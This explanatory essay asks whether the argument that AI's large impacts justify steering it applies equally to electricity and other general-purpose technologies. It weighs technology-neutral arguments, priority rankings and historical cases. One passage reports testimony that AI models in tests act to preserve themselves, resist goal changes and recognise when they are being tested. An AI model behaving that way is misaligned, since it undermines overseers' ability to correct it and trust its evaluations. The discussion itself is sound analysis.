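# Does the case for steering new technologies single out AI?

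## What is the argument for steering AI, and what is the objection to it?

Steering a technology means deliberately changing the direction, speed or terms of its development or use, through law or other means such as funding and technical standards. One common case for steering artificial intelligence (AI), the argument from large impacts, is that AI will have very large effects on the world, and a technology with very large effects is worth steering. The objection is that electricity, the steam engine and the computer had very large effects too. If the size of its effects is the only reason to steer AI, the same reason applies to any major technology, and anyone who wants special attention or special laws for AI needs a further reason.

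### General-purpose technologies

Economists call technologies like electricity "general-purpose technologies". The definition they use most comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995). Under this definition, a general-purpose technology has uses in industries across most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further invention more rewarding in the industries that adopt it.

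Electricity meets all three conditions. Almost any device can run on it, generators and motors kept improving for decades, and cheap current made it worth inventing things that would have been useless without it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of those inventions, the light bulb, as raising productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. Once everyone had light bulbs, output per hour remained higher but grew no faster than before. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because each improvement in it leads to more inventions elsewhere.

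The theory describes a loop in which a better general-purpose technology raises the return on innovation in the industries that use it, and their innovation raises the return on improving the technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, point out that the loop can be vicious as well as virtuous, so the same technology could develop differently depending on what its producers and users do. That is one reason to think steering might make a difference, and it applies to every general-purpose technology.

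(A similar phrase means something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "general-purpose AI" as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. That describes what a piece of software can do. Whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends on what the economy does with it.)

Some economists doubt that AI fits the definition. Vannuccini and Prytkova called the claim premature and thought it might never come true, mainly because they saw AI less as a stand-alone technology than as a "large technical system", infrastructure made of interlocking parts (chips, data, algorithms) that advance together. Applying the usual criteria, they found that AI had many uses but was not widely used. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 per cent of firms were testing or using machine learning, and the figures for machine vision, language processing and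 voice recognition were no higher. They also argued that AI, unlike electricity, had close substitutes, since a firm that lost its AI tools could go back to older software or to people.

Their adoption figures are now badly out of date. By March 2026 roughly 17 per cent of US firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). McKinsey put the figure at 88 per cent in November 2025, though its respondents came heavily from large corporations. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, is a general-purpose technology. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), a paper for the OECD, likewise concludes that it appears to have all three features. The point about limited use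 still holds a little, since in a Gallup poll from the end of 2025 half of US workers had used AI at work but only 13 per cent used it daily. Adoption surveys also cannot settle whether AI has close substitutes, or whether it is better described as a system than as a single technology.

The objection depends little on whether AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, or a large technical system, like the telephone network and the internet. Either way, AI has predecessors, and the argument from large impacts would have applied to them too.

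There is a second difficulty of vocabulary, and it matters more. People who expect very large effects often speak of "transformative AI", and they do not all mean the same size of effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions. The most demanding, from Holden Karnofsky in 2016, requires a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Another requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without saying what counts as radical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed to sort the uses into three levels. All three involve change that no motivated group could practically reverse, and they differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

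- *Narrowly transformative AI* would change one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. (Nuclear weapons are a useful case to keep in mind, because they were enormously important without being a general-purpose technology.)
- *Transformative AI* would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- *Radically transformative AI* would bend the long-run measures of human welfare and progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

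A person who says that AI will be transformative may mean that it will be like electricity, in which case the objection applies directly, or that it will do something electricity never did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no agreement that any single technology had ever produced the most extreme kind of change on its own, since that change came from clusters of technologies together with other changes in society. They add that AI might be unusual because it is less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

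### The argument from large impacts

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out where effort and money do the most good), set out what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument. In paraphrase:

1. What matters most is the future. An effect that carries forward to later generations is likely to be more pressing, ethically, than one that touches only the present.
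2. Technological progress is likely to make the future very different from today.
3. Among the technologies that might make especially large changes, AI stands out.
4. Therefore working on AI is a very good way to gain leverage over the future, and it is important to shape AI's development for the better.

Garfinkel laid out the argument in order to criticise it. He agreed with much of what the premises say but denied that the conclusion follows, because a technology can change the world without giving anyone a foreseeable way to improve the result.

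A longer version, on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, has a step meant to deal with that worry. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), whose main author is Katja Grace, goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI is likely to have a large effect on the world when it arrives, compared with other developments.
2. So it is more likely than other developments to alter humanity's long-term course.
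3. Other things equal, a development with larger effects on the future is more likely to be worth influencing.
4. Other things might not be equal, because some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks possible to influence.
5. So, among developments, advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

Garfinkel concludes that AI is a very good thing to work on, while the AI Impacts version concludes that AI ranks near the top of the things one might try to influence. None of the five steps mentions danger, so an enormous effect that was almost entirely good would satisfy every premise. AI Impacts nevertheless lists the argument among those for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-run prospects.

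AI Impacts lists six counterarguments of its own, several of which concern the ranking. It is unclear what counts as one development, which could be anything from modern science to a particular tweak to an algorithm. The more one lumps together, the bigger the development looks, so part of AI's apparent size may come from where one draws the line around "AI". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's remark that AI is really a cluster of technologies strengthens this worry. It is also unclear whether to compare AI with a world that never has it or with a world that stays as it is now for good, and neither is at all likely. And size may be a better guide for throwing out trivial questions than for choosing between huge ones. It is a good reason not to spend half an hour choosing jam, but it is much less help to someone deciding between AI and, say, better political institutions, where both are vast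 and one person's influence on either is tiny. AI Impacts also suggests that ease of influence deserves the same quantitative treatment as size, whereas it appears in the five steps only as a possible exception.

Little in either version is specific to AI. Suppose someone had made the same case in 1880 with "electricity" in place of "AI". Garfinkel's first two premises would stay the same, since they never mention AI. The third would become a prediction that electricity will change the world more than most technologies, which was a good prediction. The AI Impacts version would also carry over, except that someone would have to check separately whether electricity looked possible to influence at the time. Such an argument is technology-neutral, meaning that its premises name no property that belongs to one technology in particular. It picks out AI only because AI happens to score highest on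 a scale that applies to any technology.

The label "argument from large impacts" comes from Richard Ngo. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he listed six separate reasons people had given for worrying about AI, without necessarily endorsing any of them. This argument comes last in the list, which runs roughly from the most specific to the most general. Ngo stated a stronger and a weaker version of it, both about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

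On the weak version, AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, and will therefore affect the long-term future. This is a high standard, and electricity on its own would not meet it if Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are right about the historical record. But the standard concerns only size, so any technology that brought about an equally big jump would meet it. Ngo added, in brackets, a guess that AI would develop faster than the industrial revolution did and concentrate power more, and that its effects would therefore be easier to influence. Those would be real differences from steam power, but they are not part of the weak version.

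The strong version of the argument is that AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans have so much control over the world because of their intelligence, so we should expect much more intelligent entities to end up controlling our future, unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it. Ngo wrote that nobody had yet discovered any. This argument fails if we substitute a dynamo, a steam engine or a railway for AI, because only AI, of the technologies compared here, could become more intelligent than humans.

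The strong version is probably not an argument from large impacts, since it depends mainly on who ends up in control and hardly at all on the size of the economic jump. AI Impacts treats it as a separate argument, the "second species argument", which seems right. But anyone who relies on large impacts alone is then left with a case that doesn't single out AI.

### Where the objection comes from

The objection appeared in print a few months after Ngo's list, at first aimed at something narrower than the argument from large impacts. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) traced how the reasons for worrying about AI had changed since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's case had rested on the difficulty of alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and on a sudden jump in the abilities of a single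 system. Later writers had dropped the sudden jump. Others had dropped alignment as well, and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. In his summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Adamczewski observed that people had made the newer arguments in less detail than the old ones. He also credited many of the paper's ideas to Garfinkel.

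Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, then summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter's *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time*. He listed four risks that do not depend on a failure of alignment: malicious use, robust totalitarian regimes, great-power war and competitive pressure. He wrote that it was unclear why these risks were "specific to AI in particular, as opposed to any important technology", and that nobody had sketched them out in detail.

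Shah's complaint was about the risk of war that any powerful technology might bring on, not about alignment failures or the argument from large impacts. But if that complaint is fair, it is at least as fair when extended to an argument whose only premise about AI is that AI will be powerful. Garfinkel doubted that the premises were enough to support the conclusion for AI or anything else, whereas the extended version of Shah's complaint is that they would support it for far too many things.

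In the newsletter entry, Shah gave his own opinion below his summary. He wrote that the argument that motivated him most was that AI will be very impactful and that it is worth some effort to make the impact positive. This is the simplest form of the argument from large impacts, and it appears a few lines below the complaint that would seem to undermine it.

The two statements are consistent. The complaint was that nobody had shown what AI adds to certain dangers. In stating his motive, Shah made no claim about what AI adds; a person can think AI worth the effort and think the same of other powerful technologies. But he also singled out alignment failures without a sudden jump as a particularly important part of the argument. He expected people to cope with them, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity, because there was no good concrete account of why the problem would not arise or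 how anyone would fix it. He said he had no idea how likely the four other risks were. So his case may have relied less on the general argument, and more on a worry particular to AI, than his own description suggests.

### Three conclusions

Whether the objection matters depends on what someone wants the argument to establish, and people use it for at least three purposes.

Showing that AI is worth steering requires showing that its effects are large and that there is some way to improve them. It doesn't require comparing AI with other technologies. Shah's stated motive depends only on AI being worth steering.

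Another is to show that AI deserves priority, meaning more money, talent or political attention than other causes get. Garfinkel's talk was motivated by a practical version of this question. About 5 per cent of the grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, then went to risks from AI, and he wanted to know how large that share should be. The five steps on the AI Impacts wiki also end with a claim about priority. Priority is comparative because resources are limited, but AI could deserve it without being different in kind. It could come first because it had more of what other technologies also have, was easier to influence, or had fewer people already working on it.

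The strongest conclusion is that AI needs rules of its own, such as a statute or regulator that applies only to AI. None of the versions above supports this conclusion, because none contains a premise about law. A technology can be enormously important and still be governed well enough by ordinary law, such as the law on fraud, negligence and product safety. To support AI-specific rules, an argument has to show that some property of AI makes existing rules fit it badly. A technology-neutral argument is incomplete here because it doesn't identify such a property.

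"Neutral" has another meaning in law. A technology-neutral law regulates conduct or harm without naming the technology involved. For example, a ban on impersonating someone for money applies whether the fraudster uses a forged letter or a cloned voice. A technology-neutral argument need not lead to a technology-neutral law. The argument that every very powerful technology should have its own inspectorate doesn't single out any technology, but a government that followed it would set up one body for AI and another for nuclear power, each under its own statute. Conversely, a legislator worried specifically about AI voice cloning might decide that the best response is a general law against impersonation that never mentions AI.

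## Does the argument fail if it covers every major technology?

An argument can apply to many things and still be sound. The risk of fire is a good reason to put a smoke alarm in one house, even though it is also a good reason to put one in the house next door. Likewise, someone who accepts the argument from large impacts for AI must also accept that electricity and the computer deserve steering, but that isn't a strange thing to believe.

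Generality can weaken an argument in two ways that are easy to confuse. AI Impacts' list of ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, with counterarguments, contains an example of each. One argument is that AI may give some people much more power, which they may use to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic. The counterargument is that this "applies to anything that empowers humans", and so fails to show that AI is unusually dangerous. The argument could still be correct, because the counterargument denies only that it singles out AI.

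Another argument on the list is that AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare and become competent enough to control the future. The counterargument is that corporations seem to fit the same description, "so we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". This objection is more serious, because if the premises imply that corporations threaten humanity's survival, and corporations don't, then something is wrong with the premises. A defender has to find a relevant difference between corporations and AI or accept the implication. One commenter on the list accepted it, arguing that some corporations obviously could pose such a risk if nobody kept them in check.

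The argument from large impacts faces different charges depending on its conclusion. The version on this list is about danger: AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts points out that continuing to produce electricity also has a huge impact, compared with stopping, and that nobody regards electricity producers as an existential risk for that reason. This is a fair counterexample to a claim about existential risk, but not to the claim that important technologies are worth steering, because governments do steer electricity production, through licences and safety codes among other things, and few people think they should stop.

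So only the most modest of the three conclusions, that AI is worth steering, survives the objection without a further premise. The case for AI-specific rules still lacks its premise about law, and the case for giving AI priority needs the premise that effort on AI achieves more than the same effort elsewhere.

### Ranking technologies by what effort can change

The premise about priority rests partly on a calculation. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post from the effective altruism community, multiplies the importance of a problem by the share of it that one more dollar would solve. The same calculation works for technologies.

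A less important technology can be the better one to steer, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose technology A has stakes of 100, meaning that the difference between its going well and going badly is worth 100 units of whatever one cares about, and technology B has stakes of 20. A year's work by a small team would shift the outcome for A by 0.1 per cent of its stakes, which is worth 0.1 units. The same work would shift the outcome for B by 2 per cent, which is worth 0.4 units. The year is worth four times as much when spent on B, because A's stakes are five times as high but the work shifts B's outcome by a percentage twenty times as large.

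These figures describe the next year's work, and the ranking can change as work proceeds because many problems have diminishing returns. If the first teams to work on B make all the easy improvements, and another year's work on it would shift the outcome by less than 0.5 per cent, A becomes the better choice. A society with many teams might sensibly assign some to each.

The post's title suggests a rough answer to how much the size of an effect should count. "Tractability" here means the share of a problem that people solve by increasing the resources spent on it by a given percentage. If most problems lie within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability, and two fields are equally crowded, then a difference in stakes of more than a hundredfold will usually decide which ranks higher, but a fivefold difference, as between A and B, will not. People who think that AI could end humanity may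 well have a gap of more than a hundredfold in mind, and for them the size of the effect largely decides the ranking. It can't decide it entirely, because the stakes don't matter if effort can't change the outcome. According to the post, some problems may have no solution at all, such as teleportation, which the laws of physics might forbid.

### Where one technology ends and another begins

The sum also depends on what counts as a technology. Suppose A is really ten different things that share a name, each with stakes of 10. Nobody can influence nine of them, but the tenth responds well to effort. A team that divides its year evenly among all ten spends only a tenth of its time on the one it can influence, which gives the value of 0.1. If it spent the whole year on that one, and returns stayed proportional to time, it would achieve ten times as much.

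| What one ranks (invented figures) | Stakes | Shift from a year's work | Value of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A, effort spread evenly | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Technology B | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| The part of A that responds | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Each of the other nine parts of A | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Before A is split, it ranks first by stakes and last by the value of the work. Afterwards, every part of A ranks below B by stakes, but one part ranks first by the value of the work, even though nothing about the world has changed. This is the AI Impacts objection that AI looks big partly because people put so much under one heading. Judging by the table, such a heading can also hide good opportunities.

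One way out is to rank actions, such as funding a particular line of research or passing a particular rule, instead of technologies. An action has the same effects however we label the technology it acts on. AI Impacts gives another reason to doubt that "influencing developments" is the right way to look for valuable things to do: it leaves out many actions that don't respond to anyone else's. But splitting a technology into parts has its own risk, because the table relies on the stakes of the parts adding up to the stakes of the whole. They won't if the largest effects come from the parts working together.

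The label "AI" covers a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, give a real example. In a 2026 interview, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel for the next few years, but that anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix answer that the programs most useful against climate change, in fields like materials science and climate modelling, are mostly small predictive ones. The new data centres are mainly for large language models, which need far more energy and have done little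 for the climate so far. In terms of the table, Huang credits the whole of A with the benefits of one part.

Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern AI will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". That is too strong. "Vehicle" isn't a unified class either, and traffic law works by defining the kinds of vehicle it covers. There is better support for the weaker claim that rules should target something narrower than AI. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) checked existing definitions of AI against the requirements for a legal definition, found them highly over-inclusive and vague, and suggested that any definition of the term would be. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves favour targeted laws and better use of existing ones.

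### Different in degree or different in kind

A technology can stand out from others in degree, by scoring higher on a scale that applies to all of them, as A and B do in the example. It can also stand out in kind, by having a property that the others lack. The argument from large impacts relies on a difference in degree. When challenged, people who want special treatment for AI often claim a difference in kind, as happened at a hearing in the Canadian parliament.

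Mr Hardy, a member of a parliamentary committee studying how to regulate AI, raised the objection on 26 November 2025 (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). He recalled that scientists had once said a person travelling by car at 100 km an hour would die, and that many people in the 2000s had expected the internet to end work. Considering all the technology of the last hundred years, he asked, "what is so different now?"

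Malo Bourgon answered him. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment and fears that superintelligence (AI smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task) would probably lead to human extinction. He agreed that many of the people who warned about earlier general-purpose technologies had been wrong, but said that some had been right. "It turned out that nuclear weapons were real", he said, and "we treat them very differently from the Internet". He thought very powerful general AI was different in kind because a system that does the sort of thinking people do could "automate the process of automation".

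The remark about nuclear weapons is a good reply to anyone who infers from past false alarms that the next alarm is false too. Societies have already treated one technology very differently from another. But the remark doesn't show whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or the internet. Bourgon needs his second point, about automation, to show that.

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz (2025) notes that this is a common criticism of comparing the two in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The criticism would count heavily against a proposal to treat all AI like nuclear weapons, but Bourgon did not propose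 that. He told the committee that many current applications should be regulated as most new technologies are, and that the world could keep its chatbots, self-driving cars and tools for discovering drugs. He said the only thing to stop was the race to build AI that exceeds humans in every way.

Bourgon avoids most of the bundling problem because his target is much narrower than "AI", but the systems he targets may develop from the wider class. When another member of the committee suggested that today's applications would feed into research on more general systems, he agreed. One of the works in Hatz's review, a study of a treaty on nuclear missiles, argues that inspectors will need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones.

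A difference in kind does not always make a stronger case for steering a technology than a difference in degree. The case depends on whether the difference, of either sort, changes what people ought to do. Almost any technology has some property that nothing before it had. Railways, for example, were unusual in needing towns hundreds of miles apart to keep the same time, but that difference called only for standard time. An atomic bomb does what earlier bombs did on a far larger scale, and hardly anyone thinks that the same rules are enough for both.

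Bourgon's own property could be described as a new kind of technology or as the top of an old scale. Machines have long helped to make other machines, and engineers use computers to design computers. The change would be that machines supply all of the thinking. People who describe that change differently may disagree only about words.

### Could any evidence count against "AI is different"?

Critics may suspect that people who claim AI is different in kind would never give up the claim. AgentMa (2026) makes this complaint in *But AI is Different*, a pseudonymous post from May 2026. If someone argues that people can probably control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, defenders of the claim reply that slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If someone argues that AI can't rapidly improve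 itself because progress depends on computing hardware that takes a long time to build, they reply that a system a step above us would find a way around the shortage.

AgentMa calls the premise "self-sealing" because its defenders can place superintelligence outside every sample of past cases. They can assume that enough intelligence will remove any bottleneck, and the imagined system is so loosely specified that they can make it differ from a precedent in whatever way they need. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50. AgentMa also argues that scholars with full archives still disagree about how much the internet added to GDP and what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

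In a comment under the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, Luci argues that the point about forecasting works equally well against the sceptic: "Forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is as underdetermined as escaping one." (A reference class is the set of past cases used for comparison with a new one.) If armchair reasoning can't establish that AI is unlike earlier technologies, it can't establish that AI is relevantly like them either. Luci claims to be an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the matter.

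This seems right, and it means the sceptic can't treat "AI is like electricity" as the default that others must disprove. Luci also says that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the stakes are lopsided. Perhaps it is, but that reason would apply to any unprecedented technology with lopsided stakes, so this argument doesn't single out AI either.

A reply from another commenter, Vivek S, better supports the claim that AI is different. He thinks the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all human-level mental work. Electricity and television didn't do so, but they never had much of a mechanism for it, and he sees a "much clearer mechanism" for AI. Pointing to a mechanism helps because people can check each step and find any that don't work, which they can't do with the bare statement that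 AI is different.

AgentMa also overstates how untestable the premise is. Bourgon told the committee that ten years ago it was only a theory that capable systems would act to preserve themselves and resist changes to their goals, since being switched off or given new goals would stop them from finishing a task. Such behaviour has now started to appear in tests. If it hadn't, that should have counted against the theory. But Bourgon also said that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. AgentMa has a point if bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it. To answer that objection, researchers need to find out independently whether a model recognised the test. Bourgon said one sign is that a model's output sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test.

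### Three tests for a criterion

Singling out AI requires a criterion, a property that shows why AI needs treatment that other technologies do not. The three tests below are this report's own proposal and follow from the purpose of steering.

1. *The criterion separates technologies.* It has to be true of the technology in question and false, or much less true, of the ones that people are content to leave under ordinary rules. "It empowers people" fails, and so does "it will be very important" when the comparison is with electricity.
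2. *People can check it before the harm occurs.* Steering has to begin before the outcome is known, so a property that only shows up afterwards comes too late. Nuclear weapons passed this test. Hatz notes that scientists recognised, in the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test of a bomb in 1945, that such a bomb was possible in theory, and the physicist Leó Szilárd was urging his colleagues to keep their research secret before anyone had built one.
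3. *It points to a remedy.* Knowing that a technology is different doesn't tell anyone what to do about it, or even whether the rules should be stricter. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that people routinely use the supposed uniqueness of AI to excuse companies from ordinary legal duties. A useful criterion shows where to act. Bombs need fissile material, for example, so governments can control the material.

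Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, has a list that helps with checking in advance. He thinks that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst risks, the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and the personal computer and the internet in much else. He proposes five signs by which to tell whether AI is breaking with precedent:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well new models perform.
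- AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it.
- Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress.
- Labour markets, schools and the law are overwhelmed within months, where earlier changes gave them years.

People can observe these five signs, which is a good answer to the charge that the argument is self-sealing, but the signs are not equally useful for steering. Two of them, harm outrunning oversight and an overwhelmed labour market, appear only after harm has begun. The sign about trends could also mislead, because a smooth and predictable trend might still lead to something unprecedented. Self-improvement without oversight is the most promising sign, since a laboratory could notice it before anything went wrong.

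It is also close to Bourgon's criterion, the automation of automation, which does reasonably well on two of the tests. The criterion separates the AI he fears from cars and the internet, and it points to a remedy, because he thinks governments can rein in the specialised chips and enormous data centres that the race depends on. Other writers have proposed the same remedy by analogy with fissile material, though Hatz reports that the analogy has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and once someone releases the weights of a trained model (the numbers that make it work), others can copy the model without repeating the training.

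It is much less clear whether anyone can check Bourgon's criterion in time. Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who testified beside him, said he could not define superintelligence and questioned whether it made sense to put a moratorium on a type of technology that nobody could define. Bourgon acknowledged that forecasting in this field is notoriously hard. His criterion would be easier to defend if it used a narrower property that a laboratory can at least try to measure, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do without human help.

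## Could anyone have steered earlier general-purpose technologies?

The invented figures for technologies A and B depended on knowing how much a year's work shifts an outcome. For a real technology nobody knows this in advance, and for some of the biggest technologies in history the shift may have been close to zero. Garfinkel used those technologies to support his criticism of the "AI is a big deal" argument.

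Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well. The man wants his work to still make a difference today, and to know beforehand that the difference will be good. Garfinkel thought it far from clear that this man could have done much, and he thought the same of people who worked early on electricity, steel or the wheel. He argued that someone who cares most about the distant future should look for leverage, meaning something that could go one way or another and will then stay as it is, for foreseeable good or ill, for a very long time. A technology's importance may be necessary for leverage, but it isn't sufficient.

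In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) asked Garfinkel what an altruist might have tried during the Industrial Revolution. He suggested that the altruist could have picked the country that seemed most fit to lead and helped it industrialise first, or helped inventions spread faster in the hope that earlier growth would do lasting good. But England did industrialise first and become dominant, and 200 years later its position had faded. Garfinkel also suspected that existing institutions had largely settled the course of events, so that even a big organisation could not have changed it much.

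Garfinkel gave a reason for this suspicion in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. Before farming spread, he wrote, the world contained many separate communities that could neither coerce each other nor make promises others could rely on. If farming gave a community an edge, some community was bound to take it up, and its neighbours then had to follow or lose influence. Farming spread even though there is some evidence that people often preferred hunting and gathering.

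Competition doesn't always force a single result, however. An article in the law and security publication Lawfare retells an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. After the Black Death, workers in Western Europe gained power and feudalism weakened, while serfdom grew stronger in Eastern Europe. The same shock had opposite results because institutions differed slightly beforehand. The article suggests that AI could be another such "critical juncture". If so, small differences today might matter a great deal, which would meet one of Garfinkel's two conditions. The other is knowing which differences to work on, and it is hard to believe that anyone in 1350 knew that.

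### How long do early choices last?

An early choice can have a lasting effect through lock-in, when it becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. Garfinkel discussed lock-in as a separate argument for working on AI and had three doubts about it.

The first was that long lock-in is rare. He granted that the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War had shaped later events, and that choices about the major religions had lasted for thousands of years, but he could think of few other examples that had lasted even for hundreds. He also doubted that people can tell what would be good to lock in, since an arrangement that suits today's conditions may work badly if the rest of the world changes dramatically. And he thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would make a truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even if progress was quick.

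In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he was a little more open to the idea. He guessed that the American founders would be horrified by some of what their constitution has become, but pleased that the separation of powers survives. Confucius might recognise some of his own ideas in modern China. Both cases suggest that a choice can last in part, and roughly as its makers intended.

Garfinkel also described how AI might make lock-in more common. If people gradually hand economic and political decisions to software, they will write their values and institutions into code, which might be much harder to change than customs or laws. This would distinguish AI from steam power. But it depends on a world in which machines do nearly everything, and he was unsure how much today's decisions would affect such a world if the transition were slow.

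### The Collingridge dilemma

Garfinkel's Englishman struggles both to predict the results of industrialisation and to change them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two difficulties tend to come at different times. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

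Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

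The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to change.

Collingridge thought trying to predict better was hopeless. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists several of his other remedies, such as keeping options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change later than a few very large plants that need specialised infrastructure.

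Croy objects to this advice because making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. That depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge says nobody can know. Someone in 1908 who had no idea that exhaust fumes would become a problem could hardly have worked out how much to spend on monitoring them. Croy concludes that people need some ability to predict a technology's effects, and that they usually have some. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to foresee than those of the first petrol cars. Where people know very little, he recommends developing several versions of a technology and making sure that some are easy to correct.

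There is at least one encouraging case of people acting early. In the 1970s, well before genetic engineering had large effects, scientists met to discuss its ethics and wrote codes of conduct for it. Lempel, who gave these details in the interview, said that some of the norms had stuck. But he found it hard to say how much the codes had helped, because some of the norms are now out of date and the codes don't cover some experiments that many people consider dangerous.

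Even the people building AI may not be able to predict much about it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), argues that governing a technology requires knowing what it is becoming, and that AI companies don't know this either. They make models bigger, see what the models can do, and adjust. Engineers also built steam engines for about a century before anyone had a theory of how heat does work, but the owner of a steam engine knew what it could do once it was running. People often go on discovering what an AI model can do after its release.

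### Factory technology in Britain

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think people had more choice over industrialisation than Garfinkel allows. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argue that people, mostly factory owners, chose the direction of British factory technology. From about the 1770s, owners invested in machines that replaced skilled workers and in factories where they could watch and discipline the workers they still needed. Most workers gained little for two generations. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent.

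After about 1840 wages began to catch up. Acemoglu and Johnson give two main reasons. New industries, above all the railways, created new kinds of jobs, so technology now raised demand for workers as well as replacing them. Workers also gained power, through trade unions and eventually the vote, and could claim a larger share of what they produced. Parliament also changed the terms on which owners used the machines. An 1833 law barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited older children's hours, and provided inspectors to enforce the limits.

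Critics dispute several parts of this story. Allen himself thought wages recovered mainly because high profits paid for new capital, and once there was enough of it, wages rose with output. On his account, nobody had to redirect the technology. Another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, found that workers' share of national income changed little during the Industrial Revolution, and that wages grew slowly largely because productivity did. If he is right, there was less of a problem for steering to solve. Noah Smith, an economics writer who reviewed the book, doubted that anyone can tell beforehand which inventions will replace workers and which will make them more valuable.

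The history of weaving supports Smith's doubt. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn cheap, and Friedrich Engels later wrote that this at first gave weavers more work and better pay. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and hand weavers' earnings collapsed over the following decades. Someone looking at English weavers in 1780 would have had good reason to think machines were making working people richer.

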